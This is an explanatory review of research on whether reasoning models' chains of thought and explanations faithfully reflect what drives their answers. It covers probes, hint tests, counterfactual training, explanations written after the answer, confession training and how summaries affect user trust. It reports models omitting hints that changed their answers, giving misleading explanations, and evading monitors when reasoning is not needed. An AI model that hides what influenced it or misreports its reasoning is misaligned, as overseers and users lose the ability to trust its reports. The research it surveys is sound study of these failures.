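Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used three methods to predict the final answer from an unfinished piece of reasoning:

- A probe read the network's activations for the text so far.
- A forced answer made the model choose immediately.
- A monitor, which was another language model, read only the text and named the answer if the reasoning had pointed to one.

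Reasoning has been called "performative" when the model is internally confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. The sign of this is that a probe of the model's activations, or an answer forced partway through the reasoning, predicts the final choice long before a monitor reading the text can.

On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up only later. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. To measure this, Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe and the monitor became more accurate as the reasoning went on. A gap near zero means that they improved at the same rate:

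| Model | Gap on MMLU-Redux | Gap on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The gap on easy questions is partly due to the method. A probe that is already accurate can't improve much, while the monitor has to start with low accuracy because the researchers instructed it not to name an answer until the text suggested one. The measure therefore shows that the text revealed the answer late, but not that the intervening reasoning was useless.

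Individual replies show both patterns. When DeepSeek-R1 had to explain the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability above 90% before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On a question about printing a value in Python 3, the probe's top answer was at first one that would be right in Python 2. After the model noted the difference between the versions in its reasoning, the probe and the text both switched to another answer.

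In 215 of 522 MMLU replies, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. In these replies, the model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realization less than half as often as in the others (0.020 times per step, compared with 0.045). Such behavior is therefore a sign of real uncertainty, although Boppana and colleagues found that it did not consistently come before or after shifts in the probe's prediction.

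Model size mattered too. In one of the smaller models tested, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's accuracy on MMLU started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A small model may have to reason through a question that a large one can answer from recall. Lanham and colleagues had also found that larger models relied less on their reasoning on most tasks.

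The probe could also save tokens. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the model's accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The paper's abstract instead gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, so the exact savings are uncertain.

### What an early answer leaves open

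A forced answer doesn't prove that the model was already confident in it. On multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues recorded whichever option had the highest probability, so a recorded answer of C could have had a probability of 30% or 99%. The probes in *Reasoning Theater* are more informative because they give a level of confidence, which Boppana and colleagues found closely matched how often the probes were right.

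Later reasoning may also serve to check the answer. Suppose a model's first answer is right 90% of the time, and checking corrects half of its mistakes and changes no other answers. Checking would then change the answer on only 5% of questions and look unnecessary on the other 95%, but the model couldn't have known in advance which questions needed it.

Reasoning can also influence a model's answer even if the model would have given the same answer without it. Cox and colleagues found this on questions about anachronisms. When they replaced the reasoning with dots, the models changed 2% to 14% of their answers. When they replaced it with similar reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer, the models changed 52% to 78%. A developer who ran only the first test would wrongly conclude that the reasoning had no influence.

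Sometimes, though, the later reasoning does seem to contribute little. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) studied how four reasoning models decide whether to refuse a request, and found that thinking mostly continued in the direction the model had already taken. The paper notes that an early decision isn't a fault in itself, because some requests are obviously harmful or harmless. But turning thinking on didn't consistently make any of the models better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. Three became too willing to comply, and the fourth became more likely to refuse.

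The case that an answer depends on the reasoning shown before it is strongest when the model can't reach that answer any other way. In Kurtulush's tests, Qwen2.5-32B rarely solved the longest GSM8K problems without reasoning first, so most of its correct answers with reasoning must have depended on what it wrote. Boppana and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Emmons and colleagues whose title applies this idea to safety: *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. If a model has to write down its intermediate results to complete a task, someone reading the text has a chance to see them. This argument doesn't apply to tasks the model can complete without writing them down.

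### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Reasoning can influence an answer and still leave out something else that influenced it. To test this, researchers add a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues added cues, such as a suggested answer, to tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, and the cues systematically changed the models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) then tested reasoning models with six kinds of hints in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so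 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it.

Young repeated the test with 12 open models and 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, always pointing to a wrong answer. The hints that added text to the prompt changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases. A judge model then decided whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence:

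| Hint | Cases in which it changed the answer | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% |

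The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models weren't consistently better. Models were more likely to mention hints that involved breaking rules than hints that appealed to authority or to their own consistency.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, almost twice the rate that Chen, Benton and colleagues had found. But Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and the provider may have updated the model. Changing the judging method alone can also make a large difference. A second method, which searched for key phrases and used three other models to judge unclear cases, gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and 98.9% instead of 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B. These rates are therefore useful for comparing hints or models within one study, but not for estimating how often reasoning models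 in general acknowledge what influenced their answers.

Models often acknowledged the hint in the thinking block but not in the final reply. In a rougher keyword search, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the thinking blocks and 28.6% of the replies. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its thinking blocks and in none of its replies. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but a short reply may also omit the hint because it omits most of the reasoning.

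A test that counts only changed answers also misses smaller effects. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, had small reasoning models answer the same questions hundreds of times, with and without a hint from a professor, a friend or a dog. A hint multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by a factor that was, on average, about the same whether the model had considered that answer likely or unlikely:

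odds with the hint = odds without the hint × e^Δ

If Δ is 1, for example, the hint raises the probability of the suggested answer from 10% to 23%, or from 50% to 73%. In the second case, the model would often have chosen that answer without the hint. The hint is then only one of several causes, and reasoning that discusses only the others is incomplete but not entirely false.

The hints made Qwen and Gemma models more likely to choose the suggested answer even when the prompt described the source of the hint as never right. Hints attributed to a dog had nearly the same effect as those attributed to a friend, and one model wrote that it had to trust the dog's intuition.

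*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be causally faithful, meaning that it influences the answer, without mentioning the hint. It takes replies that failed the hint test, replaces their reasoning with three dots, and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the reasoning influenced the answer. However, a user who wants to know why the model chose that answer would still be missing part of the explanation.

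### Strengthening the link

One way to make sure that the reasoning produces the answer is to have a program, rather than the model, carry out the last step. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues (2023) in which the model translates a question into a formal language, such as Python code, and the program computes the answer from it. Anyone can inspect the code, but it can still misrepresent the question, and many questions are hard to express in code.

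Other methods train the model to write more faithful reasoning. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that lets a reader predict what the model would answer if the question were slightly different. In their main experiments, the difference is a hint:

1. The model answers a question with a hint and the same question without it.
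2. A second model, the simulator, reads the hinted question with the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer without the hint.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state how the hint affected it, with up to ten attempts.
4. Training makes the reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

In symbols, reasoning r counts as faithful when:

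g(x, r, y, x′) = y′

Here g is the simulator's prediction, x and y are the original question and answer, and x′ and y′ are the changed question and the model's actual answer to it. Suppose the model chooses C when a professor recommends C, but B without the recommendation. Reasoning that admits to following the professor helps the simulator predict B when the recommendation is removed, while an invented scientific argument for C would mislead it. The model also has to avoid attributing its answer to the recommendation when the recommendation had no effect.

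Hase and Potts scored the simulator with a measure that combines the share of influenced answers it detects with the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly clears:

G = √(share detected × share cleared)

Plain accuracy would be misleading because most hints don't change the answer. The hints kept for testing changed GPT-OSS-120B's answers on about 16% of MMLU questions. A simulator that always reported no influence would therefore be right about 84% of the time but have a G of zero.

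Training raised this score by about 35 points for GPT-OSS-120B, more than telling the model about the test or having it reason for longer did. Having the model rewrite its bad reasoning was five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone. The gains didn't carry over from hints for an answer to hints against one. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points when the changed question was a more general variation, such as asking for the least instead of the most.

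This training makes the reasoning more informative, but it doesn't directly make the answer depend on the reasoning. The professor's suggestion could determine the model's answer before the model writes anything, and the reasoning could then report this accurately. The model can also keep following hints as much as before, because Hase and Potts reward it for disclosing an influence, not for resisting it. They cite other methods intended to increase the reasoning's causal influence on the answer.

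Sun distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness that such training could target. Contextual faithfulness concerns what happens to the answer when someone edits the reasoning, and parametric faithfulness concerns what happens to it when someone removes the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model's parameters. Sun's method, FaithMATE, can train a model for either. The two are related, but Sun warns that training for one measure of faithfulness may not improve another, so a developer should test the trained model with measures that weren't used in training.

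## Whether an explanation written after the answer can be true

An explanation written after the answer can't have caused the answer, but it can still correctly describe what did. In tests on recent models, explanations usually helped an observer predict how the model would answer similar questions. Most of that help didn't depend on self-knowledge, since another model's explanation of the same answer was nearly as useful. An explanation can also lead to correct predictions while misdescribing how the network computed its answer.

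### What the model has to go on

A model writing an explanation has access to more than the visible text. Through attention, it can use the key-value cache, which still holds intermediate results from when the network read the question and chose its answer. The explanation can therefore be accurate in principle.

Ordinary training gives the model little incentive to produce a true explanation. The model learns to write explanations like those in its training data, or ones that human raters approve of. It can do both by working out the reason a sensible person would give.

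Suppose a model diagnoses a patient with heart disease and explains that the patient's age was decisive. It may write this because age did determine the answer, or because doctors often mention age. The explanation could be worded the same way in both cases, so researchers can't tell which is true just by reading it. They can instead change the patient's age and check whether the answer changes.

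### Inserting a word

Siegel and colleagues took this approach in their 2025 study of 75 models, using a test that Atanasova and colleagues had introduced two years earlier. It has three steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers insert one adjective or adverb into the question and ask again in a fresh conversation.
3. If the answer changes, they check whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word.

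Two of their examples show Qwen2.5-72B working on e-SNLI, where it judges whether a second sentence follows from a first. The model answered before explaining.

In one example, the first sentence describes a teacher warning her students about their behavior in a museum, and the second says she is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. The model answered "neutral" with a probability of 100%. When the researchers inserted "exultantly" before "enjoy", the answer changed to "contradiction", with a probability of 97.2%. The model's explanation was that telling students to be quiet contradicts the idea of them exultantly enjoying the trip. This explanation passes the test because it mentions the inserted word.

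In the other example, an older man sweeps the ground while someone else enters a building, and the second sentence says that the man is outdoors. The model answered "neutral" with a probability of 99.8%, and its explanation was that he could be sweeping inside. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the answer changed to "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first), with a probability of 93.8%. The new explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. This explanation fails because it doesn't mention "greyish". The man was sweeping in both versions, so the sweeping can't explain why the answer changed.

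Failing the test is stronger evidence than passing it. "Exultantly" was part of the short sentence the model had to judge, so an explanation might well repeat it whether or not it affected the answer, whereas "greyish" was a detail in a longer description.

The test also misses synonyms, because it searches only for the word itself or another form of it, and it would count a remark that the word is irrelevant as a mention. It can't detect the effect of an added reason when the question already contains a sufficient one, because the addition will barely change the probabilities, even if the model uses both.

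### Why repeating the question defeats the simple test

The original score is the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention. A model can get a perfect score by copying the whole question into every explanation. Siegel and colleagues prove this with a hypothetical model that picks its answers at random and repeats the input as its explanation. Its explanations mention every word that happens to change an answer, but they don't identify which words those are.

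A correlation solves this problem because it also counts the words that had no effect. Let a be the number of answer-changing words that the explanations mention and c the number they leave out. Let b and d be the same counts for words that didn't change the answer. The correlation is:

φ = (a · d − b · c) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

It is positive only if the explanations mention answer-changing words more often than other words. This hypothetical example has 1,000 insertions, of which 100 change the answer:

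| Explanations | Answer-changing words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Simple score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole question | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 100% | undefined |
| Mention half the words at random | 50 of 100 | 450 of 900 | 50% | 0 |
| Detailed | 60 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 60% | 0.28 |
| Concise | 40 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 40% | 0.38 |

For the copying model, the formula divides zero by zero, because there is no variation in what it mentions.

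An earlier version of the correlation, from the 2024 paper by Siegel and colleagues, measures how much the model's probabilities shift instead of recording a yes or no. This shift is half the sum of the absolute changes across all the options, which is 0.97 for "exultantly" and 0.94 for "greyish". The simpler yes-or-no version gives similar results, accounting for 92% of the variation in the earlier one, and also works for commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

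The last two rows of the table show a weakness that both versions share. The detailed explanations separate the two groups of words slightly better than the concise ones, by 40 percentage points compared with 35, but they score lower. Most inserted words have no effect (in one dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's answer), so unnecessary mentions lower the correlation a lot.

To correct for this, Siegel and colleagues asked for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". They plotted the share of answer-changing words mentioned against the share of other words mentioned, and measured the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means the explanations give no information about which words mattered, and 1 is a perfect score. If the last two rows of the table came from one model at two explanation lengths, its area would be 0.725.

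### Both orders across 75 models

Siegel and colleagues tested 41 instruction-tuned models and 34 base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. The three tasks were e-SNLI, commonsense questions with five options, and picking the sentence that violates common sense. For each dataset they used 20,000 insertions, after a model had filtered out most of the unnatural ones. Every model did the tasks in both orders, answering first and explaining first.

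Explaining before answering typically didn't make the models more accurate, and it didn't make their explanations more faithful. Siegel and colleagues suggest that the models may not have needed to reason in advance on these tasks. That fits the small gains from reasoning first on other non-mathematical questions. So on simple commonsense questions, moving the explanation below the answer probably doesn't make it less truthful. The result is weak evidence about long calculations, where the answer has to draw on the written steps.

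Larger models in the same family gave more faithful explanations, and all the measures rose with accuracy on the tasks. Siegel and colleagues warn against relying on this trend to make explanations trustworthy as models improve. Commonsense questions often have one natural route to the right answer. A capable model is likely to take that route and, if it was trained to sound plausible, to describe it as well. Its explanation is then true only because the plausible reason happens to be the real one.

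The results for the base models support this warning. These models imitated explanations written by people, while the instruction-tuned models could write their own, but neither group was consistently more faithful. The base models did better on e-SNLI and the instruction-tuned models did better on the five-option questions, and much of the difference seemed to come from the length of the explanations.

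A harder test would use questions that can plausibly be answered in several ways, and change a detail that matters to only one line of reasoning. Siegel and colleagues propose this test but didn't run it. They also point out that people most need accurate explanations when they would object to the model's real reason, and that ordinary commonsense tasks contain few such cases.

### Predicting the model's next answer

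A true explanation should tell an observer something about what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a test:

1. A model reads a short profile, such as a patient's symptoms, gives a yes-or-no answer and explains it.
2. The researchers pick a similar profile from the same dataset, usually one that differs in at most two features.
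3. A second model, the predictor, guesses how the first model will answer for the new profile. It guesses once without seeing the explanation and once with it.
4. The researchers compare both guesses with the first model's actual answer.

They report the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to about 82.0%, which is 34.7% of the possible 27.5-point gain.

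Because the new profiles come from real data, they are more natural than sentences with a random adjective inserted, and they can change two features at once. The researchers used 7,000 pairs from seven datasets, covering topics such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. They tested 18 models and averaged the results over five predictors. This table shows six of the models:

| Model | Correct predictions without / with explanation | Gain | All five predictors wrong despite the explanation |
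|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.7% / 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.2% / 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 71.0% / 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% / 82.0% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% / 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% / 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The gain was positive for all 18 models. It rose steadily with size among the Qwen models but showed no clear trend in the commercial families. The steady improvement that Siegel and colleagues found may therefore level off once models are reasonably capable.

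Part of the gain comes from correcting a bias in the predictors, which predicted too many changes. When the first model kept its answer, the predictor GPT-OSS-20B wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% with it. Mayne and colleagues count this as a benefit of explanations. But any sensible list of factors might lead a predictor to treat one small change as unlikely to reverse a decision, even if the list doesn't match the first model's real criteria.

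Predictors that were already better at guessing what a model would do also gained less from its explanations. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, while Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%.

### What the test shows about order

Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether the answer or the explanation came first and combined the results, so this test doesn't compare the two orders. All the models except the Gemma family were reasoning models. With thinking turned on, even an explanation that came after the answer could draw on reasoning the model had written before answering.

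One of their side experiments bears on the value of pre-answer reasoning. For the Qwen3 models, they gave the predictors either the thinking block or the explanation in the final reply. The explanation consistently helped the predictors more, although it averaged 135 words and the thinking block averaged 722. The prompt asked for an explanation of the decision, whereas the thinking block also contained everything else the model wrote before answering. The predictors may have had trouble finding the important factors in the longer text.

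So the thinking block, which could have influenced the answer, was a worse guide to the model's behavior than the summary written for the user. Even if the thinking block is visible, a developer who wants users to understand what a model will do in similar cases may need to provide a separate explanation.

### Self-knowledge or a good guess

A model could write a useful explanation without any special knowledge of itself, by giving the reasons that most people or models would have for the same answer. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different model family. These are the gains for the top three models in each family:

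| Family | Its own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were more useful in every model family, and the differences are too consistent to be due to chance. The Gemma models had no thinking block to reread, so at least some of the advantage seems to come from information inside the network.

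But the advantage is small. The substitute explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so a well-informed outsider could have supplied most of what an observer learned. Models that give the same answer often use similar criteria, which would make an outsider's explanation accurate too. The comparison therefore shows that self-knowledge adds little on these tasks, but the rest of the explanation could still be true.

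### Explanations that lead observers astray

GPT-5.2 gave a misleading explanation in a moral dilemma about a self-driving car. The car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue straight, citing the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Anyone who believed its first explanation would have expected it to continue straight again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

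Explanations helped observers least on moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on the diabetes dataset. For Gemma-3-12B, the gain on moral dilemmas was −30.4%, so observers would have done better to ignore its explanations.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. Across the models they list, this happened in about 6% to 15% of cases. The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right beforehand, so the figures include cases the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

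Models that answer inconsistently are also harder to predict, even when their explanations are honest. To measure this, the researchers had two models answer the same questions many times. An observer who knew each model's most common answers would have achieved gains of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. The measured gains were about 35%, so inconsistency explains a minor part of the shortfall.

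In the income dataset, explanations were more often misleading when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. The misleading cases therefore didn't look like attempts to hide prejudice. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used the most relevant features. The researchers caution that models may behave differently when they have a reason to conceal something.

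### A correct sum with the wrong explanation

Both tests so far involve changing the question and observing the answer. They can't detect a false explanation if the model's real method and the one described in the explanation give the same answers.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied the circuits inside one of the company's models. The model explained its answer to an addition problem by describing the method that children learn in school, but the researchers found that it had computed the sum differently.

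Arithmetic shows why a test based on answers would miss a wrong description of the method. In the school method, 47 + 38 starts with 7 + 8 = 15. You write the 5, carry the 1, and add 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 to get 85. Another possible method is to estimate that the total is in the eighties and separately work out that the last digit is 5, because 7 + 8 ends in 5. That also gives 85. As long as both methods work, they agree on every sum, so an observer who believed the wrong description would still predict every answer correctly.

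The mismatch isn't surprising. A network can learn to add from examples of sums and learn to describe addition from textbooks, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that its description matches the method it uses.

The explanation justifies the answer well but gives a false account of how the model reached it. How much this matters depends on what the user wants to know. A user who wants to check the sum can follow the school method and confirm that 85 is correct, but one who wants to predict when the model will make mistakes needs to know the method it actually used.

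### Training models to describe their own computations

To find errors of this kind, researchers have to compare explanations with measurements taken inside the network. The same measurements can also serve as training data. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned models to predict the results of such experiments:

L = −log p(measured result | question about the model)

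In one experiment, researchers added a hint such as "Hint: B" to an MMLU question. The trained model had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the new answer would be. Models often leave this kind of influence out of their reasoning.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the model the text "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its internal activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The trained model had to predict whether the next word would change from "France", for instance to "Italy".

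The model under study was Qwen3-8B. The table shows how often each explaining model got the whole prediction right:

| Prediction about Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing a hint | 8.9% | 58.1% | 83.4% |
| Effect of replacing activations | 5.0% | 54.1% | 64.0% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B was very poor at this. It predicted that the hint would make a difference only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that it did about half the time. Training greatly improved its predictions, and Qwen learned to predict its own behavior better than Llama did from the same kind of data.

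The result for hints may not require insight into the network's workings, because a trained copy of Qwen can work out how it would answer without the hint and report that. Llama is worse at this because its own answer would often differ from Qwen's. This method is harder to use for predicting the effect of replaced activations, and Qwen's advantage over Llama was smaller on that task.

In a third experiment, models learned to describe what kind of text activates a particular feature inside Llama-3.1-8B. A model judge scored their descriptions out of 100 against reference labels. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 after training, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3-8B and 40.1 for an untrained Llama. But the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, so the advantage extends to closely related models with similar internal activations. Llama-3.1-70B, though much larger, scored only 74.1.

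Trained on only 0.8% of the available features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure.

Li and colleagues trained a copy of a model to describe the original, which they kept fixed. Because training changes the copy, its reports may no longer be true of the copy itself, so these models don't explain themselves in the strictest sense. The questions also followed fixed formats, whereas a user would usually ask why the assistant gave a particular reply. Li and colleagues recommend checking such reports against direct experiments when the stakes are high.

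The 2026 results from Mayne and colleagues partly support the idea that models have an advantage in explaining themselves, since ordinary models also had this advantage, though it was much smaller. Mayne and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may also make everyday explanations more faithful, but they didn't test this.

### Rewarding a confession after the answer

In OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025), the model answers, then writes a report that is rewarded separately from the answer.

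A single score for the whole reply could teach the model to hide its mistakes, because admitting to a forbidden shortcut would lower the score. If the answer and the report on it are rewarded separately, the model can earn full credit for an honest report even if the answer was bad.

A report on whether the model followed its instructions has to come after the answer, because the outcome isn't settled until the task is finished. Reasoning before the answer can state a plan, but the answer may not follow it.

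The method depends on a grader that can recognize an honest report. This is easiest for visible conduct, such as whether the model skipped a required step. Causes are much harder to grade, because the text alone doesn't show which computation produced the answer. A model could therefore learn to report reliably what it did and still be wrong about why, as in the addition example. Mayne and colleagues cite the work on confessions as evidence that fine-tuning can help models report internal information more accurately, but their own experiments don't test models trained to confess.

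## What users see and how it affects their trust

Users of commercial assistants rarely see the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They usually see a summary by another model, an explanation in the reply, or only the answer. In experiments, explanations often lead people to accept more answers, but there is less evidence that they help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

### What current assistants display

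Developers who build on a commercial model can show users only what its provider returns. Anthropic never returns Claude's raw reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models return a summary by default, while newer ones return an empty thinking block unless the developer asks for one. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models and includes a summary only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a setting that turns on summaries of Gemini's thoughts.

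Open models are different because anyone can run them and read everything they generate. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is visible in full. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks companies that host these open models to return the raw reasoning unless the developer opts out.

Providers give safety and competition as reasons for hiding the reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety, and Anthropic says summaries prevent misuse. OpenAI also limits how developers can reuse hidden reasoning, partly to stop others from distilling its models. On several recent Claude models, asking for the internal reasoning in the reply may lead to a refusal.

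OpenAI's API doesn't always return the reasoning summaries that developers request. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, one developer estimated that the older o3 model returned them 25% of the time. Another had a second model write "fake" reasoning when the summary was missing. Users of that app had no way to tell the invented text from a real summary.

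### A summary is another generated text

Anthropic uses a different model to write the summary, and the model that answers never sees it. With x for the question, r for the reasoning, y for the answer and s for the summary, the process is roughly:

p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) · p(s | r)

The answer depends on the reasoning r but not on the summary s, so a summary displayed above the answer has no more causal influence on it than an explanation written afterwards. The summary can still be accurate, but only if the summarizer reports the reasoning correctly and the reasoning includes what influenced the answer.

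Both the reasoning and its summary can omit information. If the reasoning acknowledges a hint 70% of the time and the summarizer keeps 80% of those acknowledgments, the user would learn of the hint in only 56% of cases. The 80% is hypothetical, but Young found that most acknowledgments in thinking blocks were missing from the final replies.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) gives an example of a summary that introduces an error. DeepSeek-R1 had to integrate x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. It correctly wrote that the limits are symmetric and that x² cos x is an even function, meaning it has the same value at x and −x. GPT-4o-mini then summarized this as "The integrand is symmetric", which is false because the integrand is about 0.15 at x = 1 and 0.39 at x = −1.

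The final answer was right, so the reasoning was sound and the summary misreported it. The summary also left out the calculation a reader would need to check the result, as well as a passage in which R1 rechecked its method by deriving it again. GPT-4o-mini is a small, older model, so the providers' own summarizers may make fewer mistakes.

A user who sees only the summary can't detect such errors. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a user asks for the capital of France, and the summary of the model's reasoning runs to more than 70 words. It mentions possibly adding a hint of Paris's charm, but the reply is just "The capital of France is Paris." Without the raw reasoning, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether that idea was in the model's reasoning or only in the summary.

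### Judging answers that people can't check

Palod and colleagues tested how different explanations affect people who can't easily verify an answer. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Participants earned $3 plus $0.25 for each correct judgment.

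The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- The answer alone
- R1's full reasoning and the answer
- A summary of the reasoning by GPT-4o-mini and the answer
- The answer and an explanation of why it is correct
- The answer and arguments both for and against it

DeepSeek-V3, a different model, wrote the explanations and arguments without seeing R1's reasoning. In the fourth condition, V3 was prompted to explain why the answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

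| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Explanation of why it is correct | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fully support this. People who saw the full reasoning or the summary also accepted more right answers than the baseline group without accepting more wrong ones. Only the one-sided explanation increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

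The differences are also uncertain. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so the difference between two conditions has a standard error of around 7 points. Arguments on both sides lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 points compared with no explanation, a drop that could easily be chance. The 14.6-point rise in acceptance of right answers with the full reasoning is less likely to be chance, but it is less certain than the standard error suggests because each person contributed several judgments.

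Explanations improved accuracy most when participants thought they might be able to solve the problem with more time. In those cases, 47.4% of their judgments were correct with no explanation, 51.8% with the summary and 61% to 64% with the other three. When participants said they couldn't solve the problem, the figures were 46.7% with no explanation, 51.2% with the one-sided explanation and 57% to 59% with the other three. When they said they knew the answer at once, they did best with no explanation, at 80.0%, and worst with arguments on both sides, at 61.5%. Palod and colleagues chose problems meant to be too hard for the participants, so probably few judgments were of this last kind.

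### Persuasion and useful transparency

An explanation is persuasive if it makes people accept more answers. It provides useful transparency if it helps people accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. Compared with no explanation, the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8 points. It was therefore persuasive, but also somewhat informative, because acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones.

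Palod and colleagues' main measure, false trust, can hide this difference. It is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

False trust fell from 47.3% with no explanation to 43.9% with the one-sided explanation. People accepted more wrong answers with the explanation, but the rate fell because they also accepted many more right ones. The paper's text describes reasoning and explanations as increasing false trust over the baseline, but the baseline had the highest rate of all five conditions.

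How much persuasion matters depends on how often the assistant is right. Let a be the assistant's accuracy, R the share of right answers that people accept and W the share of wrong answers that they accept. The share of correct judgments is:

a · R + (1 − a) · (1 − W)

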